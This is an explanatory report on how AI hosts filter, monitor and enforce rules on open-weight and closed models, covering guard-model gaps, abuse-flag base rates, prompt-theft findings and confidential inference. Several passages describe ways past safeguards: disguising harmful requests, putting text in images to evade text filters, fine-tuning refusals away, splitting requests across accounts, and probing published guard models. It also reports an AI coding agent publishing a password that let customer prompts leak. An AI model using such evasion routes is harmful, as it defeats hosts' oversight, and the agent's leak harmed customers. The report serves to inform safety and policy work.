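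Filters also work less well outside English. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as filters, including commercial services, on 21,640 prompts and answers that native speakers wrote or checked in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. It scored each model by the area under its precision-recall curve, which averages performance over every possible threshold on a scale from 0 to 100. On translated versions of standard safety prompts, the average score was 5.7 points lower than in English, with the worst results in Tamil and Burmese.

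Llama Guard 4 lost more than most, with its score for judging answers falling from 88.1 in English to 77.2 in the Southeast Asian languages. The older Llama Guard 3 (8B) fell from 92.1 to 86.8. In English, Kang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 covered more kinds of harm than its predecessor but did slightly worse on hate speech. A host therefore can't assume that the newest guard model is better at everything.

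### Filter or model?

When a hosted model refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from the filter or from the model's own training. Most tests of filters count only total refusals. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds separately. A filter that blocks a prompt returns a fixed message, so they counted those messages, then the model's own refusals among the prompts that got through.

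In one experiment, an open guard model called WildGuard filtered requests to two open-weight models. The requests were harmful ones, sent in sets of 100 and disguised as programming exercises or formal logic. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of each set, and the models' own training led them to refuse another 34 to 44. The filter therefore accounted for 41% to 45% of all refusals.

Gaps in a host's filter matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a customer can fine-tune the refusals away and, on some hosts, upload the result. The host would then have only its filter to rely on. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the filter missed about 70 of every 100 disguised requests. Without refusals, nothing would have stopped those requests, although a host that also checks answers might catch some.

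The researchers also showed how a test can overstate how much a filter catches. When they gave WildGuard the plain request behind each disguise, it blocked 98 of 100. A real host wouldn't have the plain request, because the attacker sends only the disguised version. They found that several published testing tools make this mistake easy to make, so a high score may reflect information the filter won't have in use.

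The text filter WildGuard blocked all 100 undisguised harmful requests sent as text, and Llama Guard 3, another text filter, blocked 81. Neither blocked any when the researchers put the same words in an image. A guard model built to handle images blocked 99 in either format. On the model Pixtral, this guard cut the rate of harmful answers from 60% to 2%, while the text filters made practically no difference.

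At least one host, Microsoft, has had this gap. According to Microsoft's older documentation, its filters covered only text for two Llama 3.2 models that accept images: "Content moderation doesn't apply to images." Microsoft would still have checked the written answers, unlike Zhang and colleagues' text filters, so its customers were probably better protected than those figures suggest.

### When a host makes the model cheaper to run

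A host can also change how often a model refuses without touching any filter. Most recent open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. A host can save time and money by running even fewer, which takes a one-line change in common serving software.

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) tested how using fewer experts affects safety. It ran nine models with about two thirds of their usual experts and sent them 472 harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. Under a jailbreak that told the model not to refuse or apologise, using fewer experts raised the share of harmful answers from 46.6% to 65.0% on Qwen1.5-MoE, by 9.5 percentage points on OLMoE and by 6.6 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by less than two points on these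 three models, so a host that checked only accuracy would have seen little change.

The effect wasn't universal, since two models became safer under the same jailbreak and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b didn't change significantly. The models were fairly small, and the researchers ran them on their own equipment, so the study doesn't show that any commercial host has this problem. Busy hosts may have little reason to take the risk, because the change made most models no more than 5% faster when the software handled 128 requests at once, compared with 15% to 28% faster at eight requests.

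Most of the damage happened while the model was processing the prompt and writing its first few words, the stage that tends to determine whether it refuses or complies. The researchers ran all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, then used fewer for the rest. This kept at least 85% of the gain in speed and brought the rise in harmful answers under that jailbreak close to zero. A host that tests for refusals can apparently use this speedup safely.

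Customers may not know that a host has replaced the model they use. Together AI automatically redirects requests from an old model to an upgraded one after three days' notice, and the upgrade can include "safety tuning". If a new safety policy noticeably affects the answers, it promises two weeks' notice and no automatic switch. Even so, requests for Mistral 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, now go to Ministral 3, which is twice the size. An app maker who tested how the old model handled dangerous questions would need to test again.

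### Should customers be able to turn filters off?

The main argument for leaving the choice to customers comes from AWS, which says safety mechanisms "can't distinguish between malicious intent and legitimate business need". Its examples are police analysts reading threats, health workers processing notes about patients in crisis, and moderators reviewing abusive posts, who all need a model to handle text that filters are built to stop. Filters also disrupt less sensitive work. An answer on Microsoft's support forum acknowledges that the defaults sometimes block legitimate text containing personal information, and Microsoft's sample code for handling a blocked request uses a sentence about chopping tomatoes to practise "knife skills".

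An app maker may also be better able to filter than the host. The maker of the homework app knows its users are children and can block far more than a general host could. A second filter at the host adds delay and sometimes cost. On classic serverless endpoints, Microsoft may charge separately for the check, and it charges for both the check and the model call even when it blocks the text.

A filter that is on by default can provide a good deal of protection even if it is easy to remove, because most people who use a hosted model, like the student, have no access to the settings. When the app maker hasn't thought about filtering, whether these users get any protection depends on the default. Partnership on AI warned about this gap. An optional filter is almost useless against a determined attacker with a credit card, who can open an account and turn it off.

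Requiring approval to turn off a filter is a compromise that also puts a check on the account holder. A hospital can explain why it needs the filter off, while someone writing threats would have to invent a reason and attach a name to it. Under Microsoft's version, a small customer such as a clinic without a Microsoft account team can't apply and can only raise the thresholds. Microsoft also requires approval for the wrong categories. Many of the people asking to discuss violence or self-harm are presumably novelists, nurses and moderators. Knowing the customer would help most with malware, but Microsoft doesn't filter for malware by default, so customers need no approval there.

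## How do hosts watch for abuse, and are open-weight models watched less closely than closed ones?

Amazon and Google watch open-weight models less closely than closed ones. Both companies store every prompt sent to some of the strongest closed models for up to 30 days and search the text for misuse, and neither lists an open-weight model as subject to this monitoring. Microsoft monitors the open-weight models it sells directly in much the same way as OpenAI's closed ones. The specialist hosts, whose customers mostly use open-weight models, keep little or no text by default.

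### From a flagged prompt to a closed account at Microsoft

Suppose a debt collector uses Llama 3.3 70B on Microsoft's Foundry to write threats to people who owe him money. In a 2025 version of its documentation, Microsoft described four stages between a customer's first harmful prompt and the loss of the account.

Microsoft's algorithms use severity ratings like those behind its default filter to score customers for signs of abuse. Frequent or severe harmful content raises the score, and so do signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. The debt collector might get only an error message for requesting one threatening letter, but his score should rise if he tries forty times in a week, rewording the request after each failure.

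Microsoft may then take a sample of his prompts and the answers for review. Another AI model normally reviews them, and the monitoring system doesn't store the text that this model checks. If that model's confidence is too low, or it isn't available, a Microsoft employee may read the text instead. Microsoft keeps text for human review in a separate store for each region. Reviewers need a manager's approval to open it, and can open only what the system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers must also be located there.

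Once Microsoft confirms the abuse, it emails the customer. Most customers get a chance to explain themselves or fix the problem, which for an app maker might mean blocking one user. Microsoft can suspend or end access if the customer does nothing, or if the abuse is severe or recurs.

All this depends on what the classifiers detect. If they cover the same four kinds of harm as the default filter, a customer who writes malware will trigger few content flags, though repeated jailbreak attempts could still expose him.

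Microsoft wrote this account for OpenAI's models. In October 2025 it expanded its companion document on data processing to cover every model it sells under its own terms. In May 2026 those models included gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Large 3, so the debt collector would get the same scrutiny with Llama as with a closed GPT model. Most of the open-weight models on the list are still previews, which Microsoft warns it may monitor differently, but preview status doesn't seem to exempt a model from monitoring. The preview terms let Microsoft store prompts and answers to look for abuse, and let employees review what its automated systems flag, unless a product's own documentation rules that out.

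Microsoft also has a check for customers who try to train away a model's refusals. It lets customers fine-tune several open-weight models on Foundry, including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b. According to the data-processing document, Microsoft evaluates fine-tuned models for harmful responses and records only whether each one is fit to deploy. A customer who fine-tunes a model elsewhere would avoid this check.

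At Microsoft, monitoring depends on who sells the model, as filtering does. Microsoft describes no monitoring over time for partner models on the older serverless service, and none on managed compute.

Customers can apply for modified abuse monitoring, under which Microsoft stops storing their text and having people review it. As with turning off the filter, applicants must have a Microsoft account team or be in an eligible programme. Microsoft may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. Automated systems can still review text as it passes through. If they find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

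### Why one flag proves so little

The rarer misuse is, the more a filter's false alarms outnumber its correct flags, and serious misuse is probably very rare. If a host handles ten million requests a month and one in 100,000 is harmful, it receives 100 harmful requests. A good classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would produce 95 correct flags and about 100,000 false alarms.

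- Correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95.
- False flags: 9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999.
- Share of flags that are correct: 95 ÷ (95 + 99,999) ≈ 0.095%, or about one in 1,050.

No host could close accounts on that basis, and few would pay people to read 100,000 prompts to find 95.

Counting flags by account makes abusers much easier to identify. Suppose the ten million requests came from 50,000 accounts that sent 200 each, and five of those accounts sent all the harmful requests, 20 apiece. An ordinary account would collect about two false flags in the month, and an abusive one would collect about 21 flags in total. If the host reviewed only accounts with ten or more flags, it would almost certainly catch all five abusers. About two of the 49,995 ordinary accounts would also reach ten flags by chance, so five of the seven accounts under review, or 71%, would be abusive.

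The calculation is less reliable for real traffic because it assumes that false flags fall on customers at random. A crime novelist or a security firm will trigger the classifier repeatedly, and could easily reach ten flags without doing anything wrong. Someone then has to read what the customer wrote, which is why Microsoft follows its scoring with a review.

A single abuser is hard to spot inside a large application. If the homework app sends a million harmless requests a month, it will collect about 10,000 false flags, so the host has to look at the rate of flags instead of the number, and one abuser will barely change that rate. An abuser can also spread twenty harmful requests across ten accounts, which adds only about two flags to each. Groq (2025) forbids customers from registering several accounts to get around its limits, but it would have to notice that the accounts are linked to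 enforce that rule.

Some misuse produces no flags when a classifier checks each request separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives examples of people who coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. A host can count flags without keeping any text, but to find this kind of misuse it needs a way to examine related requests together.

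### Amazon

How much text Amazon keeps on Bedrock depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's most capable models, for up to 30 days. Automated systems search this traffic for abuse, and Amazon staff may read what those systems flag. For OpenAI's models, Amazon stores only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days. Amazon expressly exempts four models, all open-weight, from that rule: the two gpt-oss models and two versions of them built to classify content.

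If the homework app runs on a closed GPT model and a student's prompt sets off a classifier, Amazon can keep the prompt for a month and compare it with the app's other flagged traffic. Amazon doesn't keep the prompt under this rule if the app runs on gpt-oss-120b.

Open-weight models from other developers aren't among the models with special retention rules, but many closed models aren't either. AWS's *Data retention* adds the newer Claude Fable 5.2 to the models that need human review, but says, "Most models currently do not require human review." It gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose traffic Amazon never retains for review, whatever the customer's settings. At Amazon, the sharpest difference is therefore between a few recent closed models and all other models.

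A June 2026 change to Amazon's service terms, recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), gives Amazon the right to store Bedrock inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect breaches of its own policies or a developer's. The clause makes no exception for open-weight models. Amazon also says it may use automated detection on Bedrock generally, so gpt-oss traffic may be monitored even if it isn't stored. Without stored text, though, Amazon can't review earlier traffic when it notices a pattern.

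If Amazon finds a likely violation, it may email the account holder to ask how they use Bedrock. It can suspend their access to one model or to all of Bedrock if they break the rules or don't answer.

Customers who want no retention have to apply. For OpenAI's models, they apply through their Amazon account team. For Claude Fable, customers eligible for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme get zero data retention until December 31, 2026. After that, Amazon will retain their traffic too, though it plans to let them hold the encryption keys and provide the storage.

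### Google

Google applies its strictest rules to models from other developers that it designates as "Advanced AI". Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for these models and keeps them for up to 30 days. Both Google and the developer run automated tools over the logs. The designation covers every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families. It covers recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

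Google is less demanding for most of its own models. It may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days and have employees read them, but only if classifiers detect suspicious activity. Separate rules for "Google Frontier Models" cover only Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Google may log that model's prompts and responses for up to 30 days, in storage inside the customer's environment.

No open-weight model is on the Advanced AI list. Google also exempts all OpenAI models outside the four named families from the Advanced AI rules, including gpt-oss.

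It is harder to tell whether the lighter rules cover open-weight models from other developers, such as DeepSeek's. Google's heading for those rules refers to "Google models", and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* also describes the logging as being for Google models. If the rules cover only Google's own models, Google describes no abuse monitoring for DeepSeek's at all. But Google also says the rules apply to its "Generative AI Services" and bases them on a clause in its general cloud terms, which would cover any model it runs as a service. Google is probably allowed to apply the rules to other developers' open-weight models, but judging by the headings, it probably doesn't.

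Under either reading, many large companies are exempt from this prompt logging by default, because Google exempts customers who have a Google Cloud Master Agreement. A bank with such an agreement could run DeepSeek through Google without any of the abuse logging that Google describes, but would need special approval to run GPT Astra without it.

Google's penalties go further than Amazon's. Google may ask a customer to explain flagged prompts, and if the behaviour continues or is severe, it can cut off the customer's access to the AI platform or to all Google Cloud services. For a company that keeps its website and databases there, losing all those services is a much bigger threat than losing a model.

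### The specialist hosts

Fireworks AI promises in *Zero Data Retention* not to log or store prompts or answers "for any open models" unless the user opts in. The text stays in temporary memory while Fireworks serves the request, and sometimes for a few minutes longer to speed up later requests. Fireworks does log metadata such as token counts. Its Response API stores conversations for 30 days by default so that applications can continue them, but customers can turn the storage off or delete a conversation at any time.

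Together AI seems to have changed its default for storing prompts. Storage is on by default in a September 2026 copy of its *Privacy and security*, but off for new organisations in a November version of its page on zero data retention. Older accounts may still have it on. Together AI says it stores prompts for "product improvements" and doesn't mention looking for abuse. When storage is off, it keeps the model's name, the token counts and the times of requests.

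Those records could show that an account suddenly started sending 50,000 requests a night, but not whether it was asking for product descriptions or phishing emails. Together AI also advertises that it doesn't "layer censorship on top" of the models it hosts, which suggests light supervision is partly a selling point.

One exception is Together AI's "passthrough" models, which customers can use only if they turn prompt storage on. Together AI forwards prompts for these models to an outside provider. It runs models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen on its own machines, sends nothing to their developers, and lets customers use them with storage off.

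In a June 2025 help page, Groq promised to discard prompts after answering them. A separate services agreement, not Groq's *Privacy Policy*, covers its cloud customers' data. Groq's usage policy gives an email address for reporting violations. If Groq keeps no prompts, it will depend heavily on such reports or on the customer's own explanation.

The table shows what each host says it does by default, as of late 2026. It does not show whether the hosts actually do it.

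| Host | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, models it sells itself | Scoring, AI review, then human review if needed | The same, with a warning that previews may differ |
| Microsoft, partner models (older serverless service) and managed compute | No monitoring over time described | No monitoring over time described |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude Fable: all traffic kept up to 30 days. OpenAI: flagged traffic kept up to 30 days. Claude Opus 4.8: none kept for review | gpt-oss expressly excepted; no other open-weight model singled out for retention |
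| Google Cloud | Advanced AI: all traffic kept up to 30 days. Most Google models: suspicious prompts kept up to 90 days | None on the Advanced AI list; at most the lighter rules, with master-agreement customers exempt |
| Together AI | Passthrough models (not necessarily closed) require prompt storage | No text kept for new organisations |
| Fireworks | Promise covers open models only | No text kept, except by the Response API |
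| Groq | Mostly serves open-weight models | No prompts kept, according to a 2025 help page |

### Who asks for the monitoring?

The simplest explanation for the gap is that developers of closed models require monitoring before they let a host sell their models, and nobody requires it for open-weight models. Amazon's documentation supports this explanation. According to it, Amazon reviews customers' text only when a model's developer requires human review "as a condition of access".

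When Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, AWS told customers that Anthropic required it to retain inputs and outputs for 30 days and allow human review, which at the time meant sending the text to Anthropic. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic applied the same policy on every platform and wanted the data to catch new attacks that got past its classifiers. Anthropic later designated Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model". AWS explained that this status carries extra retention and review rules wherever a host offers the model.

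OpenAI also reviews and decides requests for zero data retention on GPT Astra that Google customers submit through Google. The 30-day period at Google and Amazon matches the one OpenAI uses for abuse logs on its own service, so OpenAI seems to be extending its own practice to its hosts. OpenAI doesn't serve gpt-oss itself, so it has no such practice to extend to that model's hosts.

The developer of a closed model can also withdraw it. InfoQ reports that three days after the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke every user's access, citing a US export-control directive. If Alibaba made the same request about Qwen, Amazon could comply, but customers could download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

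Capability also explains some of the gap. Amazon retains nothing for review from Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, and Google leaves older Claude models off its list. Closed developers evidently reserve their strictest demands for their strongest models, and the best open-weight models are some months behind those. Amazon's treatment of OpenAI's models is better evidence that openness itself matters, because the rule covers every closed OpenAI model on Bedrock, regardless of capability, and exempts only the open-weight ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, since gpt-oss is also older than many of the models offered alongside it. A clearer test will come when an open-weight model matches Claude Fable. Under a licence like Apache 2.0, its developer couldn't require monitoring by contract, so Amazon would have to decide for itself whether to monitor.

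Hosts sometimes monitor models even when no outside developer tells them to. Microsoft chose to apply its monitoring system to Llama and DeepSeek models, and nothing in its published terms suggests that Meta or DeepSeek asked for it. Amazon monitors Nova Forge models, which are customer-adapted versions of its own Nova models, even when customers run them on dedicated machines through its SageMaker service. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes classifiers that rate inputs and outputs and a system that checks the ratings for recurring violations. Amazon doesn't store the text, and no employee reads it. A customer who won't answer questions about a suspected violation can lose access to the service.

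Customers can also deploy Llama on SageMaker, but Amazon describes this monitoring only for Nova Forge. The method needs no stored text and no cooperation from Meta, so neither privacy nor technical difficulty is a very good reason to leave Llama out. Amazon has a more obvious interest in monitoring Nova, since people would blame Amazon for a scandal involving a model called Amazon Nova.

Google logs more of what customers do with Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) than with the ordinary version. Judging by its name, the Cyber Permissive version refuses fewer hacking requests. Claude Opus customers on Google also accept extra logging when they join Anthropic's programme for cyber work. In both cases, closer monitoring comes with looser refusals. A customer who loosens an open-weight model's refusals by fine-tuning it doesn't have to accept extra monitoring.

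Monitoring also has drawbacks for hosts, and the reaction to Fable 5 shows why a host might avoid it unless someone insists on it. InfoQ quoted a German user who called the retention rule a deal breaker, and another who couldn't legally share patient data with Anthropic without a separate contract. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that Amazon had given up its neutrality between customers and developers, which was the main reason to use Bedrock. It also found that Amazon and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether the retained data left Amazon's systems.

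Within months, Amazon changed this arrangement. In September 2026 it deleted the service terms on transferring customers' content to Anthropic, as ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows, and its own staff now review the content. In November, Google's documentation still required customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic. Anthropic apparently insists that someone keep and check the text, but is more flexible about who does it.

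### Why child abuse images get stricter treatment

Hosts handle child sexual abuse material (CSAM) under tighter rules than any other misuse, and these rules apply to open-weight models too. Amazon uses automated detection to find apparent CSAM in images that Bedrock customers send or generate, with no exception for gpt-oss or any other model. It may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that runs the CyberTipline for such reports. OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero data retention.

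The main reason is the law. US cloud providers and other online companies must report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. They have no general duty to report phishing or malware.

Child abuse material is also easier to judge than exploit code. A hired tester may need exploit code, but an image of child abuse is illegal whatever the customer intended, and hardly any legitimate customer needs to process one. Hosts can find known images by hash matching, in which software computes a short fingerprint of each image and compares it with those of confirmed abuse images. This produces far fewer false alarms than using a classifier to interpret a sentence, so the base-rate problem largely disappears. Newly generated images have no fingerprint on file, so hosts have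 to use classifiers to find them. Amazon's description of its checks covers only images, so its general abuse detection would have to catch written material.

The legal duty to report child exploitation has a large gap. Coffren (2025) pointed out in testimony to the US Senate that online platforms don't have to look for it on their services, and that their reports don't have to contain much substance. A host that neither scans nor stores content may therefore have nothing to report. Unlike OpenAI, Together AI and Fireworks make no exception for child exploitation images in their zero-retention policies, though they would still have to report anything they found.

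Companies send many more reports where the law does require them. In the REPORT Act of 2024, Congress added child sex trafficking and online enticement to the reporting duty and raised the fines for companies that knowingly fail to report. NCMEC received 5,976 reports of child sex trafficking in the first half of 2024 and 62,891 in the first half of 2025, and it credits the Act for the increase. Trafficking can't have grown tenfold in a year, so companies must have had information they weren't passing on.

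### What the public can see of enforcement

CyberTipline figures are the most detailed public numbers on enforcement, because companies file the reports under a common system. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and about 1.5 million of them had some connection to generative AI. That total is weaker evidence of active policing by AI companies than it appears, because of where the reports came from.

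More than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports came from Amazon's AI services, and they concerned material Amazon had found in data for training models, not customers misusing a hosted model. NCMEC found no actionable information about offenders or victims in them. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that the data came from third parties and that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports wouldn't be actionable. That year, Amazon and all its subsidiaries filed only 64,195 reports of any kind.

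The remaining 400,000 or so are also hard to interpret. The reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI", and Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* notes that companies mean different things when they tick it. NCMEC's total includes AI-generated images, chats, and other activity involving AI. An image made at home with an open-weight model and posted on a social network could count, even though no host was involved. The totals therefore can't show how often Bedrock or Foundry catches a customer, or whether that customer was using an open-weight model.

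There is even less public information about other kinds of misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports on accounts they have closed for fraud, hacking or propaganda, but these mostly concern their own closed models. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Groq have policies that reserve the right to act on misuse, but the policies don't give the number of accounts reviewed or closed, or of customers who successfully appealed.

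Outsiders can't tell whether a host looks for abuse and finds little, or hardly looks. Suspension counts for each model would help greatly to answer this, and Microsoft is well placed to publish them because it monitors open-weight and closed models with the same system.

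## Can a host enforce rules on prompts it does not keep or cannot read?

A host that wants to catch repeat offenders has to connect this week's requests with last week's, and the simplest way is to keep the text. But many customers choose a specialist host partly because it promises not to keep their prompts. A law firm that runs client files through a hosted Qwen model doesn't want an employee of the host or a thief reading them a month later.

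How much a host can enforce depends on what privacy it has promised. With zero data retention, the host's software processes the prompt in readable form, so a filter can block it, but nobody can review it later. With confidential inference, the host's staff and ordinary systems can't read the prompt, so a filter outside the protected hardware can't check it.

### Two million prompts with fake secrets

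Customers have mostly had to take zero data retention on trust. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an attempt to check it. Between July and November 2026, researchers at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained web links and fake credentials that appeared nowhere else, including keys to Amazon cloud accounts. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and logged every use. Anyone who tried a key must have got it from the prompt. Dragos could trace each attempt to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026).

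Dragos also mapped the companies that a request passed through. It put an image address in each request to detect any system that fetched the image, and it sent slightly faulty requests to trigger error messages from each company in the chain. Several hundred of the roughly 2,000 routes it traced included a system it couldn't identify.

The method catches only people who use the secrets they read. It would have missed a host that stored every prompt but never used the secrets, so the findings are a minimum.

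Intruders had been stealing prompts from three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft began in mid-July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest theft, the thief took all of the couple of hundred keys that Dragos had sent to one host, one per request, during a few short periods in late October. Some of the keys were in requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the thief was copying traffic as it entered the host's systems. A promise not to store prompts does not protect against such copying. Some of the requests stolen from the other two hosts carried a zero-retention setting.

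Sellers on an inference marketplace could read prompts without breaking in. They offered models at the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected the prompts. One seller, on a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. Sellers like this seem unlikely to enforce anyone's usage policy. Customers could also reach the marketplace without choosing it, because one router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

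Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab, which it doesn't name, had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. Even when a request's settings forbade collecting or keeping data, the lab opened the links roughly two times in three. The system that opened them also opened links Dragos had sent to American hosts of the lab's models. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Because Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, it concluded that the person had a stored copy of the whole prompt. But the person could equally well have had a log containing only the full link.

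### What the hosts said

The Chinese developer MiniMax described such a log on November 24. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted and stored links from some requests that other companies forwarded to it, and had automatically opened some of those links. Some of the requests were supposed to have zero retention. MiniMax said it had recorded only links and network addresses, had deleted the links, and had disabled the mechanism on the forwarding routes it had confirmed. Neither company has confirmed that MiniMax is the lab in Dragos's test.

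If MiniMax's account is right, a security system violated a privacy promise. A link can work like a password, so a host that keeps only the links from a prompt may still be keeping its most sensitive part. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

Another host, Novita, confirmed that it had forwarded some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service. An app maker may choose a host in order to keep prompts away from a model's developer, but can't tell from the answers whether the host ran the model itself.

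Together AI told customers in *Security event* (2026) that some of the prompts they sent to its shared service in June and July had leaked. According to Faisal (2026), *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, the company had collected samples of requests to three open-weight models for routine software testing and put them in a private store on Hugging Face. An AI coding agent then published a password to that store in one of Together AI's public code repositories. Someone found the password, downloaded the samples and searched them for credentials. The credentials the intruder tested included five fake ones belonging to Dragos.

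That detail supports Dragos's account, which is otherwise hard for outsiders to check because it names no hosts. The dates would also fit the earliest of the three thefts, though Dragos hasn't said Together AI was one of the three.

Together AI's response included making zero data retention the default for new accounts, which explains the change in its documentation between September and November. The company now holds less data that a thief could steal, but also less that it could search for abuse. It had never described searching stored prompts for abuse, so it has mainly lost the option to do so rather than a system already in use.

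### A router disciplines its hosts

On November 22, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts from its service. It also struck 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's version of one model) from its zero-retention list, some only as a precaution, and notified customers who might be affected. It will restore an endpoint only after the host provides assurances and passes checks. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing hosts, and is tracing network paths to find which hosts forward requests to other companies.

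OpenRouter hasn't named the three. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, relies on a post on X to identify one of them as Phala, a host that offers only confidential inference. OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month to November 11, and has sent it nothing since. For a small host, losing a router's traffic may hurt more than a fine would. OpenRouter announced on November 16 that it now powers inference on Hugging Face, so a host it removes probably loses customers there as well.

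No router appears to have announced anything comparable over misuse by users. OpenRouter could suspend accounts that several hosts have reported, or drop hosts that never act on abuse. With the hosts' agreement, it could also adapt Dragos's approach by sending them obviously malicious requests from test accounts and timing how long each host takes to respond.

OpenRouter has much stronger reasons to police leaks than misuse. A customer whose passwords leak will complain to OpenRouter and may leave, but the victim of a phishing email doesn't know which model wrote it, let alone which router carried the request. OpenRouter also doesn't store prompts by default, so it would find it as hard as its hosts do to detect repeated misuse.

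### How confidential inference works

Confidential inference replaces a host's promise with evidence that the customer can check. Miller describes the main steps:

1. The host publishes the source code of the software that will handle prompts. Anyone can compute a fingerprint of the finished software, a short code that changes if the software changes.
2. The host starts the software on a protected machine. Special features of the processors prevent the host's own staff from reading what is in its memory.
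3. The hardware signs a certificate that identifies the software it is running.
4. The customer's application compares the certificate with the published fingerprint. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can decrypt it.
5. A router or reseller may pass the encrypted prompt along, but can't read it.
6. Inside the machine, a small program decrypts the prompt and gives it to the model. The answer goes back encrypted.

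Public logs keep the certificates, so an auditor can check later what was running on a particular day.

If the homework app used this service, the host would know that the app's account had sent a message of a certain size at a certain time. It couldn't sample the prompts, have an employee check a suspicious one, or search last week's traffic for a newly discovered kind of attack. Without these checks, Microsoft's process for closing accounts couldn't begin.

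Some customers want this. NEAR AI, another confidential host, advertises "private, uncensored models" for finding software vulnerabilities before attackers do. Both a security firm with a client's confidential code and a criminal looking for vulnerabilities in that code have good reason to buy the service.

Confidential inference is still rare. Miller estimates that the hosts built around it carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. But OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, so developers of closed models may soon face the same conflict between privacy and their own monitoring.

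The protection has also failed in practice, because a certificate shows which software is running, not whether it is secure. Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside it. At NEAR AI, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that served the models inside the protected machine. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on November 8 the intruder could have observed requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them.

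Publishing the code lets outsiders look for such flaws, but they don't always find them. Volunteer reviewers had noted in August that NEAR AI's control routes for SGLang needed no password, but missed the two steps the attacker used. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, missed a weakness at the reseller Venice that would let someone with access to its servers swap an encryption key and read the answers. Flaws like these help thieves and dishonest insiders, but don't give an honest host a way to monitor its customers.

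### What a host can still do

Some kinds of enforcement need no stored text, and a few work even when the host can't read the prompt.

| Method | If the host reads prompts but keeps none | If the host can't read prompts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks single requests | Works | Works only inside the protected machine | In use on ordinary services; a proposal for protected machines |
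| Classifier that stores only scores | Works | Works only inside the protected machine | Amazon uses one for Nova Forge models; a proposal for protected machines |
| Identity checks | Work | Work | In use for some closed models; Groq reserves the right to question customers |
| Volume and timing patterns | Work | Work | Hosts collect the data but rarely describe using it against misuse |

A host could run a guard model such as Llama Guard inside the protected machine, alongside the main model. The guard would check each prompt after decryption and block dangerous ones without showing them to anyone. To catch repeat offenders, it would also have to send out some data, perhaps one score per request. Customers could inspect the published code to confirm that nothing else left the machine. No host seems to have announced such a system.

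Unlike ordinary filtering, it would let outsiders use a certificate to check that the filter was part of the software that ran. Currently, they have to trust a host's claim that it filters prompts. The drawback is that an attacker could download a published guard model and test disguised prompts on it until one got through. Attackers can already do this with Llama Guard, whichever host uses it.

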